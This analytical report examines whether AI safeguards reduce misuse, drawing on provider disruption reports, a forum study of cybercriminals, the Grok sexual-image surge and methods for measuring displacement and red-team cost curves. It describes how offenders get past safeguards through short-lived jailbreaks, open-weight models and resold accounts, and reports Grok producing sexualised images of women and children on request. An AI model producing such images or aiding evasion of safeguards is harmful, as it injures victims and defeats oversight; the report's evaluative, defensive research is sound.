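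In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, and the refusal seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. OpenAI couldn't tell which tools had replaced ChatGPT, but other reports from the user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models.

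OpenAI then searched for a hashtag named in the status report and found the campaign on several platforms. No YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's social media accounts within days. The removals probably hurt the campaign far more than the chatbot's refusal did.

The International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts that claimed to be in Israel, published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators were very likely in Russia and used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the institute's website. OpenAI found the institute by investigating those posts. The operators did not need AI for most of the site's articles, which they copied from elsewhere. Of the 36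 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies, some credited to the wrong author. Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI published its findings soon after banning the operators, too early to tell whether they had moved to another model.

Other cases show that an operation can survive losing access to a model. OpenAI banned an operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and the actor behind it later turned out to have links to an operation that Anthropic found on Claude. A network that OpenAI named "Nine—emdash Line" kept posting on X after the company banned its ChatGPT accounts, until the Philippine news site Philstar independently discovered part of it. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind them to try again.

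### Why these reports can't show prevention

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in about 20 months, including some involved in scams and hacking. This count is weak evidence of how much misuse remained. If a provider bans 20 influence operations in each of two years, but catches half of all operations in the first year and only a quarter in the second, the total has doubled from 40 to 80. A provider can estimate the share it catches only if it has some independent way of finding what it missed.

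The published cases aren't a representative sample either. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse, and that it can't see operations once they are live. It relies on public sources and other companies' data for what happens after that. Some figures come from the offenders, who may exaggerate when reporting to a superior or selling a service. For example, a Malaysian campaign's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views that Anthropic could not verify.

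It is even harder to observe what operators do after a ban. A provider's next report may include those who return to its service but not those who give up, which makes displacement look more common than it is. The report also misses operators who switch to a private copy of an open-weight model, which makes displacement look rarer. The cases can't show which error is larger.

Google's reporting has the same limits. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by adversaries. This finding is about how much attackers in general use AI. It doesn't show how much abuse safeguards have prevented, or even whether influence operations reach more people than before.

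### How persuasive is AI-written propaganda?

Single articles written by AI are about as persuasive as those written by people, so losing access to AI may do little to weaken a campaign unless it also reduces the campaign's volume. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) compared real articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns with versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Among Americans who read no article, 24% agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. The gap between the two versions closed when a person improved the prompts or weeded out poor articles.

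In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4, some of them tailored to the reader's personal and political profile. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the generic ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a static message from it. Personalisation again added little, while training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. This training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an operator wouldn't necessarily need a leading hosted model. The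 methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models tested are now well behind the best, and newer ones may persuade better.

All of these studies paid people to read or talk, which removes the step where most influence operations fail. Outside a laboratory, a campaign's effect depends on

number of posts × readers per post × effect on each reader

A safeguard that raises the cost of a post can reduce the number of posts, but readers per post vary so much that the number may hardly matter. On the generous assumption that one view in 20 changes someone's mind, the most popular Rybar tweet would have changed 7,500 minds and the least popular about three. The account with 600,000 followers could also manage without AI, since ten human-written posts a day would cost it $4.40 at Musser's average of $0.44 each. A higher cost per post therefore affects campaigns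 with an audience less than those that rely on volume, which tend to have the fewest readers.

A large volume of messages may still do harm without persuading anyone, for example by burying a dissident's posts under hostile replies or by giving officials a false impression of public opinion, as the Idaho comments did. The cost of a post is a more relevant limit on that kind of campaign, although the campaign still needs accounts wherever the platform requires them.

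One-to-one conversation also takes a lot of labour, because a person can hold only a few good conversations at once. Anthropic found an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, that was already trying to automate this work. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not notice the impersonation. The operators avoided the usual bottleneck by posing as someone people already trusted. A hosted model's provider can watch such a conversation develop and stop it midway, so its safeguards are more useful here than against a batch of tweets. The provider loses that advantage if the operators run their own model.

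### A minor cost or a source of leads

There is a strong case that model safeguards matter little for mass-produced posts. Text is abundant, the fallback is cheap, and "Stop News" continued after a ban, as the campaign against Takaichi did after a refusal. It makes more sense to raise the costs of these campaigns by removing established accounts and checking who is behind an article or advertisement.

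That argument covers only the burden a safeguard places on operators, but monitoring also produces information. A social media company usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI provider may see the plans and drafts. It may also see connections that the operators hide from the public. The LKM sites looked independent, but they ran on shared infrastructure that Anthropic could tie to a single Claude account. In the Takaichi case, the user's status reports went far beyond one campaign. They described 300 operators in a single province and thousands of fake accounts, and led OpenAI to a website it had already connected to an older Chinese network.

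Outside tips also help providers find abuse. A tip from Meta started the investigation into the Godsin articles, and Meta banned the Facebook pages involved. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a Kenyan account producing political tweets in batches of 50. Sharing information between providers in this way directly addresses displacement, because a ban by one provider is more effective if others hear about it.

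But in all three examples the AI company received the lead, and there is much less evidence that platforms act on leads from AI companies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they share what they find, and Anthropic publishes lists of domains and accounts, but neither reports how many fake accounts platforms removed as a result. Platforms sometimes acted independently, as X did when it suspended accounts in the tariff campaign. So there is good evidence that bans expose whole networks. It is plausible that this exposure also shrinks the networks' audience, but that is largely untested.

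A provider can also lose this information by enforcing its rules too early or too strictly. If a user switches to an open-weight model, the provider can no longer observe them. OpenAI doesn't know why Chinese operators used an American model to attack American AI when comparable teams had their own models, but that choice made them visible to OpenAI. If OpenAI had closed the account of the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi as soon as the model refused, it would probably never have seen the status report that exposed the campaign. Waiting is also risky, since the provider may keep helping an operation while it investigates. But that help adds little harm when it consists of short political posts that anyone can get elsewhere, so a few weeks of observation may be more useful than an immediate ban.

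## AI-assisted fraud, hacking and sexual image abuse: what offenders report

AI companies' reports describe only the offenders they have caught. Underground forums show offenders' own views, because users compare tools, sell services and complain about what doesn't work. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied these discussions to find out how far AI has changed cybercrime. They conclude that safeguards hinder abuse on a large scale even when offenders can get round them fairly easily, though their evidence is better for sexual images than for hacking.

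### How the forum study worked

The researchers used CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre of more than 100 million forum and chat posts spanning over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language instructions). After dropping threads that began before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, they had 97,895 threads, running to 10 December 2025.

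The researchers read 3,203 of the 97,895 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 to cover the range of topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern AI-assisted coding. It classified fewer than 3% of all the threads that way. The model's picks alone would have been misleading, because they were mostly long threads about coding, while the other samples showed that different uses were far more common. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

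A second sample extends the study to 10 July 2026 and brings the total to 175,290 threads. It adds about 11,000 threads a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Forum users may have started talking much more about AI, or the archive may have grown. The researchers read only 575 threads closely for this update, so its findings are less certain.

### Who gained from AI

Novices gained very little. Many asked for free access to "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had successfully used them to learn hacking or build working tools. The apparent developers of one of these chatbots left the market and admitted that anyone could get the same results elsewhere.

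People who could already code did better than beginners, mostly on ordinary programming tasks. They knew what to ask for and could recognise a wrong answer, whereas beginners often couldn't tell which part of a program had failed. For hacking itself, most people still used ready-made scripts, which circulate on the forums free or for sale. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new security flaw. From January 2026 many forum users took up Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did, but it too mainly helped people who already had the skills. Since then, people have often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

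For a beginner, using a ready-made script is often easier than working with a chatbot, and in those cases safeguards on the chatbot don't make the crime any harder.

Offenders gained most from AI in running bots and low-level fraud, where they already worked in bulk. Some fill websites with AI-written text, raise their search rankings and collect the advertising income. Others run romance scams or pose as someone else in paid sexual chats. The returns are usually small. Schemes such as selling AI-written e-books often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week and still take a lot of manual editing and copying.

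| Activity | What AI added, according to forum users | What still limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by novices | Little that ready-made scripts didn't offer | Not knowing what to ask or how to fix errors |
| Ordinary programming | Time savings for people who could already code | Checking the code and maintaining it later |
| Websites that earn advertising income | Text in bulk | Less search traffic, and search engines that demote poor sites |
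| Romance scams and sexual deception | Messages, images and cloned voices | Warier victims, and competition from legitimate chatbots |
| Sexual images of real people | Images to order, at about $1 each | The skill needed to get past safeguards |

Safeguards on AI models appear to be the main obstacle only in the last row. Some limits in the other rows come from AI itself. Website operators complain that search engines now answer questions with AI summaries, so fewer people click through to their pages. A few have responded by trying to get chatbots to recommend their brands, which is displacement from one target to another.

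### Short-lived workarounds and resold accounts

After late 2024, forum users found it increasingly hard to get the leading hosted models to answer requests they normally refuse. Methods that worked became scarce, and most failed within a week or even a few days, presumably because providers kept fixing the weaknesses. In the first half of 2026, the methods people shared were becoming more elaborate.

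Much of the offenders' interest moved to open-weight models, where a method keeps working. These models were generally slower and much less capable, and they needed a lot of computing power, but providers could not see what offenders did with them. The disadvantages will shrink as open-weight models improve.

Other offenders stay on hosted models by using someone else's account. Forum users actively trade chatbot accounts and ask for help returning after a ban, as they used to with social media. Some buyers keep hitting their usage limits and just want cheap premium access. Resale weakens identity checks because the person using the account is no longer the one the provider checked.

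In 2026, however, the researchers saw a notable increase in scams, many of them by sellers offering access to Claude that they didn't have. A cheated buyer can hardly complain to the provider, so the risk of paying for nothing adds to the real price of a resold account.

### Safeguards or lack of skill?

Hughes and colleagues accept that safeguards can't deter a motivated attacker, but argue that the added friction still prevents offenders from building large-scale operations. This is plausible, because a method that fails within a week may be enough for someone who wants a few answers but is a poor basis for a business that has to run every day. The University of Edinburgh's press office went further in *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, writing of "significant effects in reducing harm". The study examined what people wrote about their tools and didn't measure harm.

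Lack of skill alone could explain much of the result for hacking. Sellers advertised WormGPT and similar products as unrestricted, but beginners still got little out of them. If safeguards had been the main obstacle, removing them should have helped more. But these products were also weaker than the leading models. The forum evidence can't show what beginners would do with a leading model that had no safeguards, so the effect of safeguards on hacking remains unknown.

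The researchers also rely partly on what was missing from the forums. They argue that if AI had given offenders a real advantage, someone would have started selling tools or guides there, as happened with earlier innovations. Yet they interpret two declines in discussion differently. Threads about AI-written articles peaked early and then dwindled, which they read as a sign of success, perhaps because the methods worked and people no longer needed to ask. Threads about dark AI also dwindled, but from this they infer that the tools were of little use. They have some basis for the distinction, since the article writers had reported successes while many users of dark AI had complained. But this means that their conclusion about dark AI rests mainly on the complaints, and the drop in discussion adds little support.

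Successful offenders have good reason to keep quiet, and the most capable may never post on an open forum. The study excludes states and serious organised crime by design. It also contains little about deepfake fraud against companies, which more professional groups appear to commit.

Capable groups do use AI. Hughes and colleagues discuss a cyber-espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, whose operators used AI to automate existing open-source tools, though critics pointed to a high failure rate. The forum data also end before December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided. Beginners' poor results with older, weaker models are therefore a bad guide to what they could do with either of these.

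### A jump in reports after ChatGPT's release

A study of crime reports seems to contradict the forum study. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) compared reports in two databases before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Website and server administrators use AbuseIPDB to report internet addresses that attack or spam them, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. Like the booter studies, this one uses an interrupted time series, but it separates a sudden jump at the release from a change in the weekly trend afterwards.

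The weekly number of addresses reported to AbuseIPDB jumped by 1.12 million (95% range 625,000 to 1.61 million), a 24% rise over the roughly 4.6 million expected from the earlier trend. Weekly reports to Chainabuse jumped by 722, a 76% rise over a base of about 950.

The rise in malicious addresses may not have lasted. After the release, the trend was lower by 16,670 addresses a week. Luu and Samuel call this change trivial next to the initial jump of 1.12 million, but it accumulates every week. By October 2023, when the data end, it adds up to about 790,000, which leaves only 330,000 of the jump. The change in trend narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is unclear whether the effect faded.

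In the main model, reports of cryptocurrency scams grew faster after the release. When Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and the correlation between neighbouring weeks, the jump in reports remained significant, but the faster growth was no longer significant. The main model's coefficients also imply about 163,000 reports in total, while the paper counts 281,115, so the weekly series seems to omit many of them.

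The jumps could have other causes. Both databases count reports, and companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new participants could raise the total without any increase in attacks. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and controlling for the price of Bitcoin would not remove scams aimed at FTX customers. Luu and Samuel say a control series, a comparable count that AI should not affect, would strengthen such an analysis, but their models don't include one. They also advise caution about inferring causation.

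The timing makes ChatGPT a less likely cause, because offenders need time to learn a new tool. Forum discussion of jailbreaks and reselling OpenAI credit picked up only some months after ChatGPT's release.

The study compares the periods before and after ChatGPT existed, so even if ChatGPT caused the jumps, the study cannot show whether they would have been larger without its safeguards. The two studies also do not necessarily conflict. If experienced fraudsters sent more scam messages and ran more bots, reports could rise while novices remained as bad at hacking as before.

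### How Grok made sexual images trivial

Sexual images allow a more direct comparison, because for a few weeks a mainstream tool readily made images that its main competitors refused to make. The tool was Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok's account for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly.

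In December 2025, users increasingly asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European campaign and research group AI Forensics, reports that plain requests were enough to get such images. About 95% of the posts in its sample that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted sexualised images of men and children, and put the share at 65%, or about three million images, including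 more than 23,000 of children.

According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh separately counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, which is consistent with the 200,000 a day implied by Conger and colleagues' estimate. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the higher rate, Grok produced that many sexualised images about every five hours, though a still image takes far less work than a video and Grok's images were often less explicit.

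X had offered free image generation with daily limits. Such limits restrain one person who wants thousands of images but hardly affect many people who each want only a few. Most of the people in this second group were probably marginal offenders who would not have looked for a specialist tool.

However, Grok had been just as easy to use in the nine days before Musk's post on 31 December, so ease of use did not set off the surge. The post brought publicity, and perhaps the impression that this was harmless fun. In situational crime prevention terms, the platform's owner had given users an excuse.

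### The paywall and what followed

By 9 January X had restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" and "not effective". The restriction does seem to have reduced the number of images considerably. AI Forensics found that verified users had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. A subscription also makes users easier to trace. But the critics' objection was partly moral, since X was still selling the capability, however few images users made.

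On 14 January X announced a second set of limits (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Its Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Because the later figure covers only the day of the announcement and the day before, probably either X had already introduced some filters or paying users were asking for different things.

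If the number of images fell by 78% and the share showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%, the number showing people in minimal attire fell by about 96%. This is a rough estimate because it relies on an assumption about how subscribers behaved. Some of the decline might have happened without the limits, as the craze passed and governments opened investigations. On 3 January, Musk had warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

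Users could also go to Grok's standalone app or website. The paywall did not cover the app, which Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) described as still free, and the second set of limits covered neither the app nor the website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This alone doesn't prove displacement, because the website had been producing explicit images before X imposed any limits. Researchers would need counts from before and after, but images made on the website are private by default. Any shift from X to the website would help victims in one way, because a private image doesn't appear in public under their own photo, but it would also make the image harder for victims or regulators to discover.

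The limits on X seem to have had a lasting effect. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a WIRED investigation in which researchers said the new filters appeared to have reduced the digital undressing of real people. Such images had become noticeably rarer on X, and users of deepfake forums were complaining. But WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women among several hundred public links on Grok's website. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused WIRED's test requests, while Google's Gemini refused one and fulfilled another.

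The evidence from the companies is weaker. In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that Grok's image tool had launched without proper safeguards, in breach of privacy law. The commissioner also concluded that X and xAI had not yet shown that their new safeguards worked. The two companies have since agreed to report on this regularly, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

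A company can also remove a safeguard as quickly as it added it. That may be why the British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

### Paid nudification services

People who wanted such images but lacked the skill to make them could already pay someone else to do it. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 forum advertisement that offered to make a nude image of any girl for $1, or 90 images for $75. They take such services as a sign that safeguards on mainstream tools had some effect, since few people would pay for something a free chatbot would do on request. They also suggest tracking these prices as a measure of friction. But a single advertisement is weak evidence, and it gives only an asking price.

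At the bulk price, the 1.8 million sexualised images that Grok made of women would have cost about $1.5 million, and probably few of Grok's users would have paid it. But a dollar is trivial to someone who wants a single picture, so money can't be the main obstacle. The buyer also has to find a seller, trust a stranger with the payment and the photo, and accept that the transaction is plainly shady. On X, the same person only had to type a sentence, as thousands of others were visibly doing. These small inconveniences may deter casual offenders more than the price does.

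Partial safeguards have much less effect on committed offenders. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Deanna Davy and Samantha Lundrigan on dark-web forums, where people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material retrain models themselves, so limits on Grok don't affect them. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says the problem on X also extends well beyond Grok. Marsh adds that X blocked the group's research, which makes it harder to find out where Grok's former users went.

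The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026). The ban, introduced by an amendment to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Judging by the booter market, closing nudification services, or making them hard to find and pay for, should put off many casual buyers, at least for a while, because most of them, like booter customers, presumably couldn't do the job themselves. Sellers who need only a new domain will probably reopen within days, unless the authorities also act against the companies that advertise them and process their payments.

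## How to measure whether a safeguard reduced misuse

The EU's ban on nudification apps could close apps without reducing the number of people who appear in fake nude images, because a closed app's customers can move to one that is still open. Counting closed apps will be the simplest way to judge the ban, but it won't detect this movement. AI providers have a similar problem with their own safeguards, since they can easily count the actions they take against offenders but can't easily track what those offenders do next.

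### Refusals, bans, cost and harm

People often confuse four quantities: the requests a model refuses, the accounts a provider bans, the extra time and money offenders spend because of safeguards, and the harm safeguards prevent. Suppose a provider tightens its safeguards against the team that wants 10,000 comments on a trade bill. The team's software retries every refused request, and the team replaces each banned account for a dollar.

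| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 100 | 2,000 |
| Accounts banned | 0 | 20 |
| Cost to the team | $100 | $120 |
| Comments published | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Refusals and bans rise sharply, but the public receives the same comments. Both counts can also fall when a safeguard works, because offenders who expect a refusal stop asking. The cost to the team is more informative than either count, but raising it prevents harm only if somebody gives up or does less.

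Real ban counts are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million of the previous half-year. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or the same offenders may have opened more accounts. Anthropic also changed the grounds it lists for bans. In August 2025 it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. It may therefore have banned some users only because they live in an unsupported region.

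### Calculating the net effect

To estimate the harm prevented, an evaluator has to estimate how much abuse would have occurred without the safeguard, both on the protected service and elsewhere. Criminologists use three counts, each taken before and after the measure. *R* is the count where the measure applies, *D* is the count where offenders might go instead, and *C* is the count in a comparison group that the measure does not affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the total net effect, which John Eck and Shane Johnson proposed, is

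[*R*₀ × (*C*₁/*C*₀) − *R*₁] + [*D*₀ × (*C*₁/*C*₀) − *D*₁]

This version comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. The first bracket is the number of incidents prevented where the measure applies. The second is the number prevented elsewhere, which is negative if abuse has moved there. The ratio *C*₁/*C*₀ adjusts both for changes that would have happened anyway.

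Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change elsewhere with the change where the measure applies:

(*D*₁/*C*₁ − *D*₀/*C*₀) / (*R*₁/*C*₁ − *R*₀/*C*₀)

Suppose abuse on the safeguarded service falls from 1,000 incidents a month to 600. Abuse rises from 500 to 650 on alternative services and stays at 1,000 in the comparison group. The total net effect is (1,000 − 600) + (500 − 650), or 250 incidents prevented. The quotient is (0.65 − 0.50)/(0.60 − 1.00), or −0.375.

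According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, a quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled only part of the gain, and one below −1 means that it cancelled all of it. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. In the example, misuse equal to 37.5% of the reduction reappeared on other services, so displacement was partial.

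The quotient is misleading when the safeguard has failed. If abuse rose from 1,000 to 1,100 incidents on the protected service and from 500 to 550 elsewhere, the quotient would be +0.5, which looks like diffusion even though total incidents rose by 150. An evaluator should therefore check that abuse fell on the protected service, relative to the comparison group, before calculating the quotient.

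The comparison group can also change the answer completely. In the table, only the comparison group's final count changes, while the counts for the protected and alternative services stay as they were.

| Comparison group, before and after | Total net effect | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 800 | −50 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 to 1,000 | 250 | −0.375 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 550 | −0.08 |

A simple before-and-after count of misuse is especially unreliable for AI because the number of users changes so quickly. The safeguard achieved nothing if misuse was already falling everywhere, but if misuse was growing by a fifth, the safeguard prevented more than twice as much as it first appeared.

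Neither formula includes a margin of error. If incidents were independent, the estimate of 250 would have a range of about 80 to 420 from random variation alone. With counts a tenth as large, the estimate would be 25 with a margin of about 53 either way, which is too uncertain to show any effect. One team can cause hundreds of incidents, so incidents are not fully independent and the real margins would be wider.

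Both formulas also treat every incident as equally harmful. In the example, the gain disappears if each displaced incident does more than about 2.7 times the harm of each one prevented. An evaluator who expects offenders to turn to something worse should measure harm or financial loss as well as the number of incidents.

### What counts as nearby for an AI model

The evaluator also has to decide where to look for displaced abuse. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises choosing places, targets or methods that offenders could plausibly turn to. For a burglary-prevention scheme, these usually include the surrounding streets. For an AI model, the nearest alternatives are best understood as the ones that are easiest to switch to. From easiest to hardest, these may be a new account on the same service, a rival chatbot, an open-weight model on a commercial host,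 a privately run model and human labour.

Suppose abuse rises by 60 incidents on rival chatbots, by 90 on commercially hosted open-weight models, and by 300 with private models and paid writers. The comparison group is again unchanged.

| Alternatives included | Displaced incidents | Total net effect | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chatbots | 60 | 340 | −0.15 |
| Also commercially hosted open-weight models | 150 | 250 | −0.375 |
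| Also private models and paid writers | 450 | −50 | −1.125 |

The last row would reverse the conclusion, but it is the one row nobody can fill in from providers' data. Anyone who calculates a net effect should therefore list the alternatives they left out.

Counting incidents across too wide an area makes displacement hard to detect. If the evaluator counts 50,000 incidents across the whole internet, 150 displaced ones add only 0.3%, less than the count would normally vary by chance. The Bogotá policing experiment had this problem. The guide suggests trying both a smaller and a larger area, which for AI could mean the two or three most similar chatbots first and then all known services.

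Finding a comparison group is harder. Nearly every chatbot is a possible destination for people banned from another, so evaluators can't also use it to estimate what would have happened without the ban. If an evaluator used the alternative services in the example as the comparison group, their rise from 500 to 650 incidents would look like a general upward trend, and the safeguard would appear to have prevented 700 incidents (1,000 × 1.3 − 600) instead of 250. A better comparison might be the same service in a country where the safeguard does not yet apply, or a type of abuse that it doesn't cover. But the more closely a comparison group resembles the offenders of interest, the more likely some of those offenders are to move into it.

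### Turning testers' hours into an estimate of risk

A developer may also want to estimate the effect of its safeguards before releasing a model, when there is no abuse to count. Clymer and colleagues show how in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their example concerns large-scale harm by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

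Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need. Paid testers try to get the model to fulfill these requests, and a grader scores each answer they obtain from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that relates the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent evading safeguards, including time penalties for bans. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

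The risk estimate also requires experts to judge how often novices try to cause the harm and how long they persist. With *N* attempts a year and damage *H* from each success, the expected damage per year is

*N* × *H* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long novices keep trying. Safeguards stretch *p*(*t*) over a longer period. If a novice can make *Q* useful requests a week with an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks, where *E*(*r*) comes from the cost curve. The developer calculates the damage with the safeguarded model, subtracts the damage expected if it did not release the model, and treats the difference as the risk the model adds. (The published formula for the no-release case uses the success curve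 of the unprotected model, which is evidently a misprint.)

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year. Those who persist long enough have a 10% chance of success, and the others have none. The project needs 100 requests, which take 20 weeks at five a week. Evading the safeguards adds 30 weeks.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes a year |
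|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 60 | 3% | 0.3 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 4 |
| Model with safeguards | 50 | 5% | 0.5 |

Without safeguards, the AI model adds an estimated 3.7 successes a year, and with them it adds 0.2. But only one input to these estimates, the extra 30 weeks, came from the testers. If 20% of novices would persist for 50 weeks, rather than 5%, the safeguarded AI model would add 1.7 successes, more than eight times as many, with the same test results. Clymer and colleagues describe the model behind these estimates as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and recommend cautious assumptions.

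### Do the testers resemble offenders?

The developer in the safety case hires testers for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who perform much worse than the rest. The testers may attempt the easiest requests first, and they receive a score for each answer, whereas a novice often couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. These conditions should make the testers faster than the average novice, so the developer's estimate of the risk is, if anything, too high.

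However, offenders share what they find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the earlier model answer harmful biological requests. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar, but a novice who finds the method on a forum can skip that work. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by having their testers keep working after release and letting them search the internet and buy methods on black markets, as an offender would.

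Testers also risk only a bonus, while an offender may risk arrest. The testers can't try illegal ways of getting past identity checks, so experts have to estimate how well those would work. Cautious assumptions about novices also don't cover other offenders, such as a state-backed team with its own engineers, which may be quicker than the testers.

A cost curve applies only to the type of request that the testers tried. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, one model's safeguards held out for about five hours against biological requests but only about 10 minutes against other harmful ones. For the comments on the trade bill, there would hardly be a curve, because each request looks innocent. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. That rules out using it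 for many sexual images, since a single picture is enough to harm the victim.

A curve of attack success over time is still much more useful than the percentage of attacks that succeed. Suppose half the attacks on each of two models succeed within 10 hours, but most of the successes come in the first few minutes on one model and in the last hour on the other. The success rates are the same, even though successful attacks on the second model usually take far longer. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) therefore uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate the time until a safeguard first fails within a fixed budget. This method can also include tests in which the safeguard never failed, by treating the time to failure as at least as long as the budget.

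FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated, for four leading models, what a low-effort attacker would spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for the weakest model. For the two strongest, FAR.AI found no such method and put the cost at more than $14,000. These figures are search costs, not market prices. The search is a fixed cost, so if somebody spent $14,000 to find a method and 1,000 people used it, the search would have cost $14 per user.

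### Displacement in the safety case

The safety case compares releasing the model with not releasing it. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it doesn't measure whether safeguards discourage people from trying. How it accounts for other models depends on what the experts include in the no-release case.

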